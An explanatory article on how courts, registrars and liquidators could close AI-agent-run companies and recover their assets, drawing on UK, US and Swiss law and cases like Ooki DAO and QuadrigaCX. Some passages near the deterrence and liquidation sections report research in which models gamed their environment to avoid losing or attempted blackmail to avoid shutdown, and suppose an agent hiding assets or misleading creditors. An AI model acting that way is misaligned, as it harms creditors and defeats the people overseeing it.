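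The identity checks make it easier to spot people who serve as directors in name only for many companies. Each person uses one personal code for every role, so Companies House can link the roles together. The hired directors whom LoPucki described, with more than 4,000 companies each, would now stand out. But a long list of directorships doesn't prove that someone is a nominal director, because corporate groups often appoint the same few people to many subsidiaries. Linking roles also wouldn't reveal a nominal director who has only one company.

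Companies House also plans to check the people who file documents for companies, which would put a verified human between the agent and the register. It has postponed these checks until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026). Even then, a human could lend an agent their login or approve whatever it produced.

The United States has moved the other way. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, required most small companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) which individuals owned at least a quarter of them or substantially controlled them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the US. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report.

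This matters for AI-run companies because companies had to name on the form the people who controlled them, which the state registers leave out. The founder of a memberless LLC would have had to name a human who controlled it, invent one, or fail to report, and the last two would have broken federal law. But the reports would not have led directly to strike-off, because they went into a database that the public cannot search, and the penalties were fines and prison, not dissolution. The exemption therefore mainly took away a possible clue for investigators.

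State officials could still investigate some companies themselves. Delaware's Secretary of State may check whether a corporation's annual report is true, demand to see its books and question witnesses under oath. This could reveal that a listed director had never heard of the company. But a Delaware LLC does not file an annual report, so it never has to list anyone the state could question.

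## Can a court order an AI-run company to close?

A court can order an AI-run company to close, usually without anyone from the company taking part. If an AI agent files every form on time, a registrar has no reason to act, but a creditor or a government can still go to court, where a company that doesn't respond will usually lose. Someone has to apply, though, and each procedure is open only to certain people. A company with no owners has nobody who can use the procedure designed for owners.

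| Procedure | Who may ask | What they must show | Available if the company has no owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency petition (UK) | A creditor, among others | The company cannot pay its debts | Yes |
| Involuntary bankruptcy (US) | Usually three creditors | The company is generally not paying its debts | Yes |
| Public-interest petition (UK) | The Secretary of State | Winding up is in the public interest, and just and equitable | Yes |
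| Cancellation or revocation (Delaware) | The attorney general | The company abused or misused its powers | Yes |
| Owner's petition (UK and US) | A member or shareholder | For example, deadlock, oppression or an unworkable agreement | No |
| Organisational defect (Switzerland) | A shareholder or creditor; the register office can also refer a case | The company lacks a required body, or has another listed defect | Yes |

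### Creditors with unpaid bills

Creditors have the simplest case because they don't have to prove anything about how the company is run. The *Insolvency Act 1986* lets a UK court wind up a company that cannot pay its debts. A creditor owed more than £750 can leave a formal demand at the company's registered office. If the company has not paid or reached a settlement three weeks later, the law treats it as unable to pay.

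A company can lose a winding-up case by not responding, so the procedure works against a company whose agent has crashed. A working agent could pay the bill or dispute it. UK judges normally dismiss a petition if the company has substantial grounds for disputing the debt, and the creditor must then sue for the money before trying again to close the company.

US federal law lets creditors force a company into bankruptcy. This normally takes three creditors with undisputed claims totaling a little over $21,000, but one creditor with a claim that large is enough if the company has fewer than twelve creditors. If the company doesn't contest the petition in time, the court has to grant it. The company would need a human to contest it, because federal courts let companies appear only through a lawyer.

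The federal procedure is particularly useful against a Delaware LLC, because creditors would otherwise have to wait until the LLC's certificate is cancelled to ask for a receiver. Creditors of an insolvent Delaware corporation can ask for one at any time.

Governments are creditors too, since nearly every company owes tax. Swiss authorities used to collect tax debts from registered companies without bankrupting them. The Swiss government's SME Portal reports in *Sharp rise in bankruptcies… and in business start-ups in 2025* (2025) that since January 2025 they have had to start bankruptcy proceedings instead. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Sharp rise in bankruptcies in 2025* (2026) counts 12,485 bankruptcy proceedings against companies that year, 61.2% more than in 2024, and suggests that the new rule may be the reason. An AI-run company in Switzerland that paid its suppliers but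 not its taxes would now be much more likely to go bankrupt.

None of this helps against a company that pays its bills but cheats its customers. A cheated customer can petition as a creditor, but must first sue, win damages and fail to collect them.

### Petitions by the government

Governments can ask a court to close a solvent company. In the UK, section 124A of the *Insolvency Act 1986* lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, petition to wind up a company if doing so appears expedient in the public interest. The minister must rely on specific kinds of information, such as the results of company investigations, inspections under financial services law or fraud inquiries. The court then decides whether winding up would be just and equitable. The power isn't available if a court is already winding the company up.

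The minister has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities, usually with evidence from the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates companies. The law firm Farleys explains that, under a 2006 decision, the test is whether the company's conduct is "inherently objectionable". The test concerns what the company did, so the minister would not have to show that any human intended it.

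HMRC, the tax authority, has a newer power to petition courts to close businesses that promote tax avoidance. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, reports a case in which the judge thought that courts should treat these petitions much like public-interest ones. In a public-interest case, the judge noted, the court decides on all the evidence and can order the company to disclose documents and its witnesses to face cross-examination. Companies get a real chance to defend themselves because the order would end their business whether or not they were insolvent.

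An AI-run company would struggle to defend itself in court. Its nominal director, if it had one, might know nothing about the business, and a lawyer can't cross-examine an agent's logs, so the government's evidence would probably go unanswered.

A company's failure to explain itself isn't always enough for a court to close it. In a 2021 case against three companies, described by Erskine Chambers, the High Court had to decide whether it could wind up a company in the public interest for failing to explain why it had received money. The court dismissed the petitions against two of the companies. This suggests that a minister could not close an AI-run company merely because nobody there could account for its decisions, and would also need evidence of harm.

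The government can move fast when it has such evidence. In *Allso v Secretary Of State For Trade & Industry*, a judgment published by the National Archives, the minister alleged that Simon Allso had used several companies to commit fraud. The court put provisional liquidators in charge on 3 November 2003, the day the minister presented the petitions. A provisional liquidator takes control before the court has decided whether to wind the company up, which would matter a great deal if an AI agent could move the company's money in seconds.

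In the US, the closest equivalent is a lawsuit by a state attorney general. Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate of formation for abuse or misuse of its powers, much as they can ask it to revoke a corporation's charter. The court can then appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the company. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, an attorney general can seek to dissolve a corporation that obtained its articles by fraud or has continued to exceed or abuse its legal authority.

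An attorney general might argue that running an LLC with no members is an abuse of the LLC form. That argument is untested, and it would be weaker in states whose statutes expressly allow an LLC to go without members for a time. Evidence that the company had defrauded people would be a much safer basis for a case. Attorneys general have seldom used their power to ask courts to close companies in modern times, so a small company might escape attention for years.

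### Petitions by owners

A memberless company has no owner who could petition a court to close it. An owner's petition is also of little use against two LLCs that own each other, because the only member entitled to petition against either one is the other LLC, which the same software controls.

Human owners, where they exist, can ask a court to close the company without the unpaid debt or official investigation that outsiders need. In the UK, a shareholder must usually have held the shares for at least six of the previous eighteen months before petitioning, but someone who inherited them is exempt. If a founder died and left an agent running the business, the founder's heir could therefore petition immediately. An heir who had inherited enough of the shares would find it cheaper to vote to wind the company up.

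### Switzerland's remedy for a missing director

Swiss law comes closest to treating the absence of humans as a reason to go to court. Article 731b of the Code of Obligations, in the English version in Lawbrary's *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, lets any shareholder or creditor apply to the court if a company lacks a legally required body, such as a board of directors, or if that body is wrongly composed. Other grounds include a badly kept share register and the loss of the company's legal address.

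The court can give the company a deadline to fix the problem, under threat of dissolution. It can appoint the missing body or an administrator, decide how long the appointment lasts and make the company pay for it in advance. Or it can dissolve the company and order its liquidation under the bankruptcy rules, even if the company is solvent.

CMS Law-Now's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court grants rights of appeal to third parties* (2016) describes a company whose shareholders had fallen out so badly that they couldn't elect a director. Two creditors took it to court under article 731b. According to LALIVE's *Corporate litigation guidance on court measures to remedy organisational defects* (2024), the Supreme Court stressed in 2022 decisions that the public interest in fixing an organisational defect promptly generally outweighs shareholders' private interests.

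A case can reach the court even if no shareholder or creditor acts. Under article 939, reproduced in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911*, a register office that finds an organisational defect must set the company a deadline to fix it and, if the company doesn't, refer the matter to the court. The court must then take the necessary measures.

Swiss courts routinely handle proceedings to dissolve companies for organisational defects. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *2024 nahmen die Konkurse weiter zu* (2025) reports 2,835 of them in 2024, up 10.4% from the year before. Many probably involved companies that nobody was using any more, since the SME Portal's *Bankruptcy as a result of defects in the organization of the company* says that register officials often use the procedure to remove businesses that have stopped trading but are still registered.

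A Swiss company run by an agent with no director would fit the article exactly. A company with a passive human director might not, because it formally has the required body. An applicant could try to show that the director had unlawfully delegated the job to software, but would need evidence from inside the company.

UK law has a milder remedy, which lets the Secretary of State direct a company with no human director to appoint one. A company that disobeys commits an offence. A fine might persuade an agent to hire a nominal director, which would satisfy the direction without giving any human real control.

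### Delivering papers when nobody is there

A court normally requires proof that the defendant has had notice of the case. This is easy to show for a registered company, because the law names a place or person to receive the papers. In the UK, someone delivering a winding-up petition can leave it at the registered office if no director, employee or authorised person is there to take it. In the US, delivery to the company's registered agent is enough.

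Unless a working agent reads the papers and hires a lawyer, the court can then go ahead without the company.

If a court orders the company to close, an outsider has to carry out the order because the company has no one to do it. After a winding-up order in England and Wales, the official receiver automatically becomes liquidator. In a US bankruptcy liquidation, a Justice Department office appoints a trustee. German courts can appoint an emergency director for a company that has none, if an interested person asks. These appointees gain the legal power to run the company, but they have to obtain its passwords and private keys separately.

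### Ooki DAO, the nearest real test

The closest a court has come to applying all this to a leaderless organisation is the case that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, brought against Ooki DAO. A DAO is a group whose rules and funds are run by programs on a blockchain. Ooki DAO differs in important ways from a company with no human in charge, because it was not a registered company and it had human participants.

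The software began in 2019 as a trading platform run by an ordinary LLC called bZeroX. It let customers bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to the DAO, including the administrator keys that could change the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. The DAO's token holders voted on how to use those keys. According to the CFTC, the founders thought the change would put the platform beyond the reach of regulators.

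The CFTC sued in September 2022. It could not find an address or officer for the DAO, so it sent the lawsuit through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the website's discussion forum. On 3 October the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this as valid service.

Four cryptocurrency industry groups objected that the DAO was a technology, not an organisation, and that the CFTC should have found individual token holders to serve. Judge William Orrick rejected both arguments in the court's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that because the CFTC could have sued the LLC for how it used the keys, it could sue the group that now held them. He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which in California means a group of two or more people joined for a common lawful purpose.

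The ordinary Californian rule for serving such a group assumes that it has an address, so Orrick relied on a fallback rule that allows any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice". He cited a 2002 appeal decision that allowed service by email on a business that preferred to be contacted that way. There was also good evidence that the notice had arrived. Token holders discussed the lawsuit in the forum, the DAO's Twitter account mentioned it, and there was an online vote on how to respond. As a precaution, Orrick also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

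Such evidence would be harder to gather if only software read the messages. Under the fallback rule, the method must be likely to give notice, so a judge might accept a chat box answered by a bot. But the Ooki decision doesn't settle this, because the court relied on people's reactions.

Nobody appeared for the DAO, and Judge Orrick concluded that this was a deliberate strategy. On 8 June 2023 he granted the CFTC a default judgment, so it won without a trial and he took its well-pleaded allegations as true. The *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542, the legal maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations, and permanently barred the DAO from breaking the commodities law in the same ways again.

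He also ordered the removal of the DAO's website, and said this might be the only way to make the ban effective. The CFTC (2023) explained that the order covered web hosts and domain registrars as well as the DAO. This part of the order is the most relevant to AI-run companies, because a hosting company has staff who can obey a court even if the defendant doesn't.

The order did not require anyone to shut down the trading software on the blockchain, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. Without the website, most customers would have struggled to reach the software, but a skilled person could still use it directly. It is unclear how much trading stopped or whether anyone paid the penalty. Token holders could have used the administrator keys to suspend trading, but the judgment did not put a receiver in charge of the keys.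 A liquidator of a registered company would at least have had the legal right to demand them.

### Looking for humans to pay

The Ooki judgment was against the DAO, not its individual token holders. In the earlier order on service, Orrick doubted whether the CFTC could make individual token holders pay. But the CFTC settled with the founders, in an order that held them liable as members of the DAO for debts arising from the DAO's violations.

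Other plaintiffs have sued the people behind a DAO, arguing that it is a general partnership. Under US state law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to form a partnership, and each can be liable for all of its debts.

In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users who had lost cryptocurrency in a theft sued Ooki DAO under its earlier name, along with some of the people and firms behind it. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego ruled that the DAO could be a general partnership. As the law firm Proskauer explains in *From Code to Consequence*, anyone who held its governance tokens at the relevant time could then be liable for the whole loss. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on the tokens of Lido, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards, sued the DAO and four investment firms. In November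 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco let the case proceed on the theory that Lido was a general partnership. The judge allowed claims against three of the firms as partners, because the complaint plausibly alleged that they had helped run it, and dismissed the claims against the fourth.

Both rulings came early in the cases and decided only that the claims could go forward. The courts looked beyond the software for people who could pay, but this works only if the business has human co-owners. A memberless LLC has none, and even an LLC with human members normally protects them from its debts. Registering a business as an LLC therefore makes it easier to sue and close, but harder to make anyone else pay its debts.

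Unregistered software with no token holders would be the hardest case. With fewer than two people involved, it could not be an association or a partnership, so plaintiffs might have no organisation to sue. They would have to pursue the developer or whoever hosts the software.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, cited *Sarcuni* in support of his government's bill for companies that need no human shareholders, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. He argues that software which makes its own judgements in unpredictable conditions needs limited liability to exist at all. Limited liability would remove the risk that token holders face in the DAO cases, but creditors could then claim only the company's own assets.

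### Does the threat of closure deter an AI agent?

A court order closing a harmful company can protect the public whether people or AI agents run it, as long as someone also stops the software. The threat of such an order is less certain to make an AI agent behave well.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI will be harder to deter. As Trowers & Hamlins summarises his argument, a human chief executive fears both the company's bankruptcy and prison, while an AI can face only bankruptcy. Human directors also risk disqualification and personal liability for trading while the company is heading for insolvency.

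Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the best case on the other side in *How to Count AIs*. They argue that an AI agent doesn't need to feel fear, or anything else, for penalties to work. It pursues goals and adjusts when an approach becomes too slow or expensive, such as by switching tools or moving a task to a faster machine. Almost any goal also takes money and computing power, so an agent that expects to lose these by breaking the law has a reason to obey it. In their simulation, language models respond to changing legal incentives. This is useful evidence that models can take penalties into account, but a real agent would also have to learn what the law was and judge how likely it was to get caught.

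Their argument holds only if the penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't change Betty's behaviour. If the twins share goals and don't mind which of them succeeds, Anna might take the blame on purpose, or give her money to Betty before a court can seize it.

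When copies of one agent run several companies, closing one may do little harm to the agent if the others can pursue the same goals and have already received the closed company's money. To deter the agent, a court would have to reach all of the companies. Arbel and his co-authors want to solve this with a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, whose assets would belong to one group of agents with shared goals.

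Closure is also a weak threat to a company that is nearly broke. A human director still has savings and a reputation to protect, but an agent whose only resources are in the company has almost nothing left to lose. An agent that can be deterred because it is sensitive to losses also has a reason to resist closure. Harari cites research by Palisade Research, a non-profit, which found that models from OpenAI and DeepSeek exploited their environment to change the result when they were likely to lose a competitive task. An agent facing insolvency might similarly hide assets or mislead creditors.

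Harari's argument is strongest for companies close to failure and for agents that keep money elsewhere. If a court can reach substantial company assets, Arbel and his colleagues are probably right that losing them would matter to the agent. Courts can still deter the people who set up these companies, as the CFTC's action against bZeroX's founders shows, but only if someone can identify them.

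## How would a liquidator gain control of the assets and stop the agent?

A liquidator can take over most of an AI-run company's assets without the agent's help, because banks, hosting companies and other businesses hold them and will obey a court. The main exception is cryptocurrency whose private key only the agent has. The coins still belong to the company, but a court cannot make software hand over a key.

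The liquidator first has to find out what assets the company has. Squire Patton Boggs' *Investigatory Powers Quick Guide* points out that a newly appointed liquidator has no personal knowledge of the company. Normally the directors supply the bank details and accounts. If the company has no human in charge, the liquidator has to start with outsiders, such as the creditors who asked for the closure and the firms that bill the company.

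It would also make sense for the liquidator to contact the bank and the web host before writing to the company, because an agent that reads the company's email would learn of the appointment as soon as the message arrived. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models, under certain conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Although these were tests, they are a reason not to warn the agent in advance.

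### Which powers work when there is nobody to question?

Under the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a UK court can order anyone holding property or records that appear to belong to a company to give them to its liquidator. This works as well for an AI-run company as for any other, because the order goes to whoever has the property.

The Act also requires certain people to answer the liquidator's questions or risk a fine. They include everyone who has ever been an officer of the company, and anyone who, in the year before the liquidation, helped to form it or worked for it, even as a contractor. The duty would cover a nominal director, and also a contractor who set up the agent eight months before the liquidation and might know far more than the director. It would not cover a founder who formed the company three years before the liquidation and never held office or worked for it.

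The court can still summon that founder, or anyone else it thinks has information about the company. It can issue an arrest warrant for a person who fails to appear, and order people to hand over any company property that the questioning reveals.

None of this works on the agent itself, but its logs and stored instructions are probably company records, so the liquidator can demand them from whoever stores them. A liquidator with access to the agent's account could also ask it where the money is, but would need to check the answer against bank and blockchain records.

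Having a human to punish does not guarantee cooperation. Three Arrows Capital, a cryptocurrency hedge fund, collapsed in 2022. That October, a Singapore court ordered its founders, Zhu Su and Kyle Davies, to disclose their dealings with the fund to its liquidators. When they did not comply, the court sentenced each of them to four months in prison. Zhu was arrested in September 2023. The Star's *Ex-boss of crypto firm jailed* (2023) reported that Davies's whereabouts were unknown.

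*Three Arrows founders fail in appeal for orders to disclose crypto fund* (Oh, 2025) reports that Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the disclosure order in 2025. But the court set aside a separate order that let the liquidators examine Zhu, because they had already decided to sue him and should therefore follow the ordinary rules of litigation. A liquidator looking for the founder of an AI-run company could face both problems.

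Liquidators can also get out of the company's contracts. In England they can disclaim an unprofitable contract, and in the US a bankruptcy trustee can reject one. The other party can then claim for its loss alongside the other creditors. The liquidator doesn't need the company's cooperation to do this, but does need to know that the contract exists, and an agent might have made thousands of small ones.

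### Can a liquidator undo payments that an agent made?

A liquidator who wants to undo a payment sues the person who received it, so it may not matter that the company had no directors. In the US, a bankruptcy trustee can generally recover payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy that favoured one creditor over the others, whatever the reason for them. Exceptions include payments made in the ordinary course of business.

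English law makes it harder to reverse payments if an agent chose which bills to pay. A court can reverse a payment that favoured one creditor only if the company was insolvent at the time and a desire to put that creditor in a better position influenced its decision to pay. Judges normally look for this desire in the directors' minds, so the liquidator would have to persuade a judge to look for it in the agent's logs or in the instructions a human gave it. The law presumes the desire if the creditor is connected with the company, as a director would be, but a company with no humans may have few connected creditors.

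English courts can also reverse a transfer for which the company received much less than the property was worth, and this rule doesn't require any such desire. Money that an agent had given away would therefore be easier to recover than money it had used to pay one genuine creditor ahead of the others.

Some claims require a director. For example, the liquidator of an insolvent British company can sue its directors for continuing to trade when they should have known that it could not be saved. Without a director, the liquidator could try to show that someone had been running the company behind the scenes or had knowingly taken part in a fraud. If no human knew what the agent was doing, there might be nobody to sue.

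### Who can hand over each asset?

| Asset | Who can obey a court order | What the liquidator can get |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank | The balance |
| Cloud computing account | The hosting company | The data, and a way to switch off the agent |
| Domain name | The registrar that manages the name | The website address and email |
| Stablecoins | The issuer | A freeze, and possibly replacement coins |
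| Cryptocurrency on an exchange | The exchange | The coins |
| Cryptocurrency held only by private key | Nobody, unless a human or a business also has the key | Nothing without the key |

**Bank accounts** are the easiest assets to take control of. The balance is a debt that the bank owes to the company, and the bank can pay it to the liquidator even if only the agent knows the password. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) describes a March 2026 report by the Taskforce, a group that advises on how English law applies to digital assets. According to DLA Piper, the report explains that knowing a bank password is not genuine control, because deleting an entry in the bank's ledger does not cancel the debt.

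Recovering a failed company's assets can depend heavily on banks and people, as it did with QuadrigaCX, a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2019 after its founder, Gerald Cotten, died. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Where did the funds go* estimates that the company's bankruptcy trustee recovered or identified assets worth C$46 million. The largest part was C$25 million that a bank, CIBC, had frozen and later released. Cotten's widow returned assets worth about C$12 million, a contractor had C$6 million in bank drafts, and payment processors held C$600,000. An AI-run company would probably have a bank and payment processors too, but there might be no family or contractor to pursue.

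Ernst & Young's *Notice to Creditors* (2023) announced a first payment of 13.09% on accepted claims of C$303 million. The securities commission found that Cotten had lost about C$115 million trading against his own customers under false names, so lost keys were not the main reason for the shortfall.

**Cloud computing accounts** matter because they hold the records and often the agent itself. Cryptopia, a New Zealand cryptocurrency exchange, went into liquidation in May 2019 after hackers stole from it. Phoenix NAP, a hosting company in Arizona, stored the database that showed which customers owned which coins. Snider and Bourgeois (2019) explain in *The Cryptopia Exchange Insolvency and the Importance of Data Assets* that the host ended its contract with Cryptopia and refused access to the data unless it received about $2 million.

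The liquidators asked a New York bankruptcy court for emergency protection, and on 24 May 2019 the court extended the automatic stay to Cryptopia's US assets. The stay stops others from taking or interfering with a bankrupt company's property. In return, the exchange had to pay for two months of service, according to Rosario and Palley's *Liquidation of New Zealand crypto exchange reaches NYC bankruptcy court*. Brave New Coin's *Cryptopia liquidator updates stakeholders* later reported that the liquidators had recovered the database.

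Records were valuable in the liquidation of the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptopia. *Liquidators' 14th Report to Shareholders and Creditors of Cryptopia Limited (in Liquidation)* (Ruscoe and Moore, 2025) reports that the liquidators had returned more than NZ$487 million to 16,850 account holders. They had to reconstruct some transactions from the blockchain because the exchange had never fully reconciled its coins with its customers' balances. An AI agent might keep better accounts, but a liquidator would still need access to them.

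In the UK, the *Insolvency Act 1986* prevents a web host or data storage company from making payment of old bills a condition of continuing to supply a company in liquidation. The supplier can, however, require the liquidator to guarantee the new charges personally. Few liquidators would want to do that while an agent was still buying computing power, so they would have a strong reason to shut the agent down quickly.

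Shutting the agent down too quickly could destroy evidence, so the host should first cut off the agent's access to money and the internet, then copy its data, and then switch it off.

**Domain names** are worth securing even if they have little resale value. The registrar, the firm that manages the company's registration of the name, can transfer control to the liquidator. This normally includes control of email sent to addresses at that domain, which may reveal customers, suppliers and other accounts.

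Someone who gains control of a failed company's domain can use it to harm creditors. In February 2021 an imitation of QuadrigaCX's website appeared at the exchange's original web address, according to Miller Thomson (2025), the law firm that represents its customers. The firm warned customers not to enter their passwords.

Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Tether and Circle, the companies behind the two largest, can block an address from sending or receiving their coins. A liquidator without the agent's private key could therefore still stop it from spending them. To pay creditors, the liquidator would also need the issuer to provide replacement coins or their value in dollars, and the issuer would probably want a court order first. A liquidator couldn't recover bitcoin this way because it has no issuer.

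### Cryptocurrency with no one else holding the key

Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it. The Taskforce report, as DLA Piper summarises it, compares holding a private key to holding a physical object, because the holder can move the coins whatever a court decides. If a wallet needs several keys and humans hold enough of them, a court can order those people to sign. If an agent holds the only key, there is no person the court can order to sign.

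The law is not the obstacle. In an earlier legal statement, the Taskforce concluded that digital assets count as property under the Insolvency Act. According to Shoosmiths' *Navigating Digital Assets in Insolvency*, the statement also says that courts can order people to disclose private keys. The statement is not binding, but a human who knew the key would probably have to reveal it. South Square's *Crypto and Insolvency* explains that the key itself is not property because it is only information. The company therefore owns the coins, but the liquidator needs the key to reach them.

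QuadrigaCX shows what can happen if nobody finds the keys to a company's cryptocurrency. On 6 February 2019, the day after a court gave the company protection from its creditors, it accidentally sent cryptocurrency to wallets that it could not open. A detailed search did not find the keys. In December 2022, someone moved the bitcoin out of those wallets. According to Miller Thomson, the trustee confirmed that it had not done so. Someone else may therefore have had the keys all along, or found them.

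A liquidator of an AI-run company might have a better chance of getting the keys than Quadriga's trustee did. Cotten could have memorized a key or written it on paper, but an agent that makes its own payments must keep the key, or access to a service that signs for it, in its computer systems. If those systems run on a rented server, the host may be able to copy the key along with everything else. A key held only in the server's temporary memory would be lost when the server shut down, which is another reason to preserve the data before switching anything off.

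A liquidator who obtained an agent's key would need to send the coins to a new wallet immediately, because anyone else with a copy of the key could still use it. When the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptopia was hacked, its liquidators moved its assets to a more secure system because nobody had identified the source of the hack. A former employee also stole funds from the exchange's old deposit addresses.

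If a human takes the coins first, suing for them may be more complicated than suing for a stolen car. In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li* (2026), the English High Court held that conversion, the usual claim for wrongly taking someone's goods, does not cover digital assets. DLA Piper says claims such as unjust enrichment and breach of confidence remain available.

British insolvency officials have had little practice recovering crypto. The Insolvency Service reports that 59 insolvency cases involved recoverable crypto in 2024/25, up from 14 in 2019/20. Its estimated total value rose from about £1,400 to more than £520,000, which is still only about £9,000 per case.

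### Can the liquidator sell or delete the agent?

A liquidator's options depend on which parts of the agent the company owns. Most businesses that use a powerful AI model rent access to it from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The liquidator cannot sell a rented model, but the provider can close the company's account, which stops the agent unless it can switch to another model.

If the company uses an open model, which anyone can download, it has a copy and a licence to use it. The liquidator can delete that copy, but this would not affect anyone else's. The copy would be hard to sell, because buyers can download the same model themselves.

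The parts specific to the company are more likely to be valuable. They include its code, the agent's instructions and memory, its customer records, and any changes to the model from training on the company's own data. The company might not own all of them. In English law, a contractor usually keeps the copyright in code unless the contract transfers it. In the US, code that no human wrote may have no copyright protection. The third step of Bayern's technique, in which the founder transfers the intellectual property to the LLC, would help a liquidator here.

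Liquidators have a duty to get the best price they reasonably can, so they should not delete software that somebody would pay for. If they sell it, the buyer could keep the agent running. This may be good if the agent ran a useful service, but it would be bad if the court had closed the company because the agent was cheating customers. The ordinary rules on selling assets focus on price, not on whether software is safe, so in that case the liquidator could ask the court for directions before selling anything.

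The liquidator can reasonably delete the agent if it has no value, but should keep its logs for as long as creditors or investigators might need them. English law protects liquidators from liability for seizing someone else's property by mistake if they had reasonable grounds to think they were entitled to it and were not negligent. This protection would be useful if they took control of a server containing another business's software.

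### What if the agent keeps trading?

An agent might keep trading after a liquidator is appointed if it runs on a server the liquidator has not found. Once a British court orders a winding up, any transfer of company property since the date of the petition is void unless the court approves it. In the US, a trustee can usually recover unauthorised transfers made after the bankruptcy began. These rules help recover money from recipients but do not stop the agent from making more payments.

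It is less clear whether the agent's new contracts would bind the company. The liquidator can withdraw the agent's authority, but a customer who had not heard of the liquidation might argue that the company still seemed to be trading. Customers might also keep sending money. In Cryptopia's liquidation, the court allowed the liquidators to treat cryptocurrency that arrived after their appointment as mistaken deposits, which they could return to the intended account holders after deducting costs. A similar order would protect customers who paid the agent after the liquidation began better than leaving them to claim alongside the other creditors.

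A dissolved British company cannot make a contract. In *Cotronic v Dezonie* (1991), a man had signed a building contract for a company after its removal from the register. The Court of Appeal held that the contract had no legal effect, but that the builder could still claim reasonable payment for the work. If an agent did the same, no human would be in the builder's position. A customer who had paid and received nothing would have to try to recover the money from whoever got it.

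The customer could also ask a court to restore the company. A restored company counts as having existed all along, so it could become liable for what the agent did while it was dissolved, although it might have nothing to pay with. Customers who dealt with a US LLC's agent after the LLC's certificate was cancelled would face much the same problem.

A human who knowingly kept the agent running could be liable for its debts or for fraud, but a web host that knew nothing about it probably would not be. If nobody knew that the agent was still running, the customer might have no one to sue.

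Arbel and colleagues propose a company for AI agents that could act only by using a secure digital certificate. Any action without the certificate would have no legal effect. Other businesses could check the certificate before dealing with an agent, so if the certificate stopped working when the company closed, they would know not to trade. This would not stop a customer who failed to check from dealing with the agent.

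### What creditors would receive: an example

Suppose an LLC run by an agent has $40,000 in the bank, $25,000 in cryptocurrency that it holds itself, and $90,000 in unsecured debts. Its creditors force it into bankruptcy in the US, and the bank pays the $40,000 to the trustee.

Federal law limits the trustee's pay to 25% of the first $5,000 that the trustee pays out, 10% of the next $45,000, and 5% of amounts above that up to $1 million (CustomsMobile, *Limitation on compensation of trustee*). The table assumes that the trustee receives the maximum and that there are no other costs.

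| | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Money collected | $65,000 | $40,000 |
| Trustee's maximum pay | $6,500 | $4,750 |
| Left for creditors | $58,500 | $35,250 |
| Creditors receive per dollar owed | 65 cents | 39 cents |

Finding the key is therefore worth $23,250 to the creditors, a little less than the coins' value because the trustee's pay also rises. If a specialist charged $10,000 to search the company's servers, the search would be worthwhile only with at least a 43% chance of success. If the search failed, creditors would receive 28 cents per dollar. Trustees might reasonably leave small amounts of cryptocurrency alone.

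Tax debts often rank ahead of ordinary bills. If $15,000 of the company's $90,000 debt was for priority taxes, the tax authority would be paid in full. The other creditors would get 27 cents per dollar without the key and 58 cents with it.

If the trustee never found the key and the agent was still running on a server nobody had found, it could spend the $25,000 on hosting. At $500 a month, the money would last more than four years.

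If the agent had stopped, the coins would stay where they were, and a court could reopen the case if the key turned up later. If the coins had quadrupled in value to $100,000 by then, the company would have had $140,000 to cover $90,000 of debts, which would leave a surplus even after costs and interest.

Quadriga's customers had a similar worry. The court had valued their claims at April 2019 prices, including about C$6,739 for each bitcoin. Miller Thomson warned that if the trustee recovered coins that had since risen in value, the surplus might go to the shareholders, including Cotten's estate. A memberless company has no shareholders to receive a surplus.

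## What happens to companies left on the register after their assets are gone?

A company with no money, no business and nobody to answer its letters can stay on the register for years. Liquidating it costs money it doesn't have, and nobody earns anything by doing the work. Many countries therefore let a registrar or a court remove such companies without a liquidation.

People often call these companies zombies. The word is confusing because economists use it for firms that still trade but cannot cover their interest payments, and because it groups companies in quite different legal positions.

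### Dormant, abandoned, dissolved and struck off

Owners may lawfully keep a company dormant, for example to reserve a name or hold land. A British company is dormant if it has no significant accounting transactions during the year, but it still has to file simple accounts and a confirmation statement. In India, according to the legal news site TaxGuru, dormant status is for companies formed for a future project or inactive for two years.

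An abandoned company is still registered, but its owners have stopped looking after it. It has the same legal powers as an active company until the registrar removes it.

Companies that have dissolved but not been wound up are mainly an American problem, because in the US dissolution comes before winding up. A Delaware LLC that has lost its last member can be in this position while its AI agent is still taking orders.

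A struck-off company has left the register, but someone may be able to bring it back.

| Situation | Does the company exist in law? | May it trade? | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Yes | Yes, but it then stops being dormant | The registrar can treat it as abandoned |
| Abandoned | Yes | Yes | The registrar will probably remove it |
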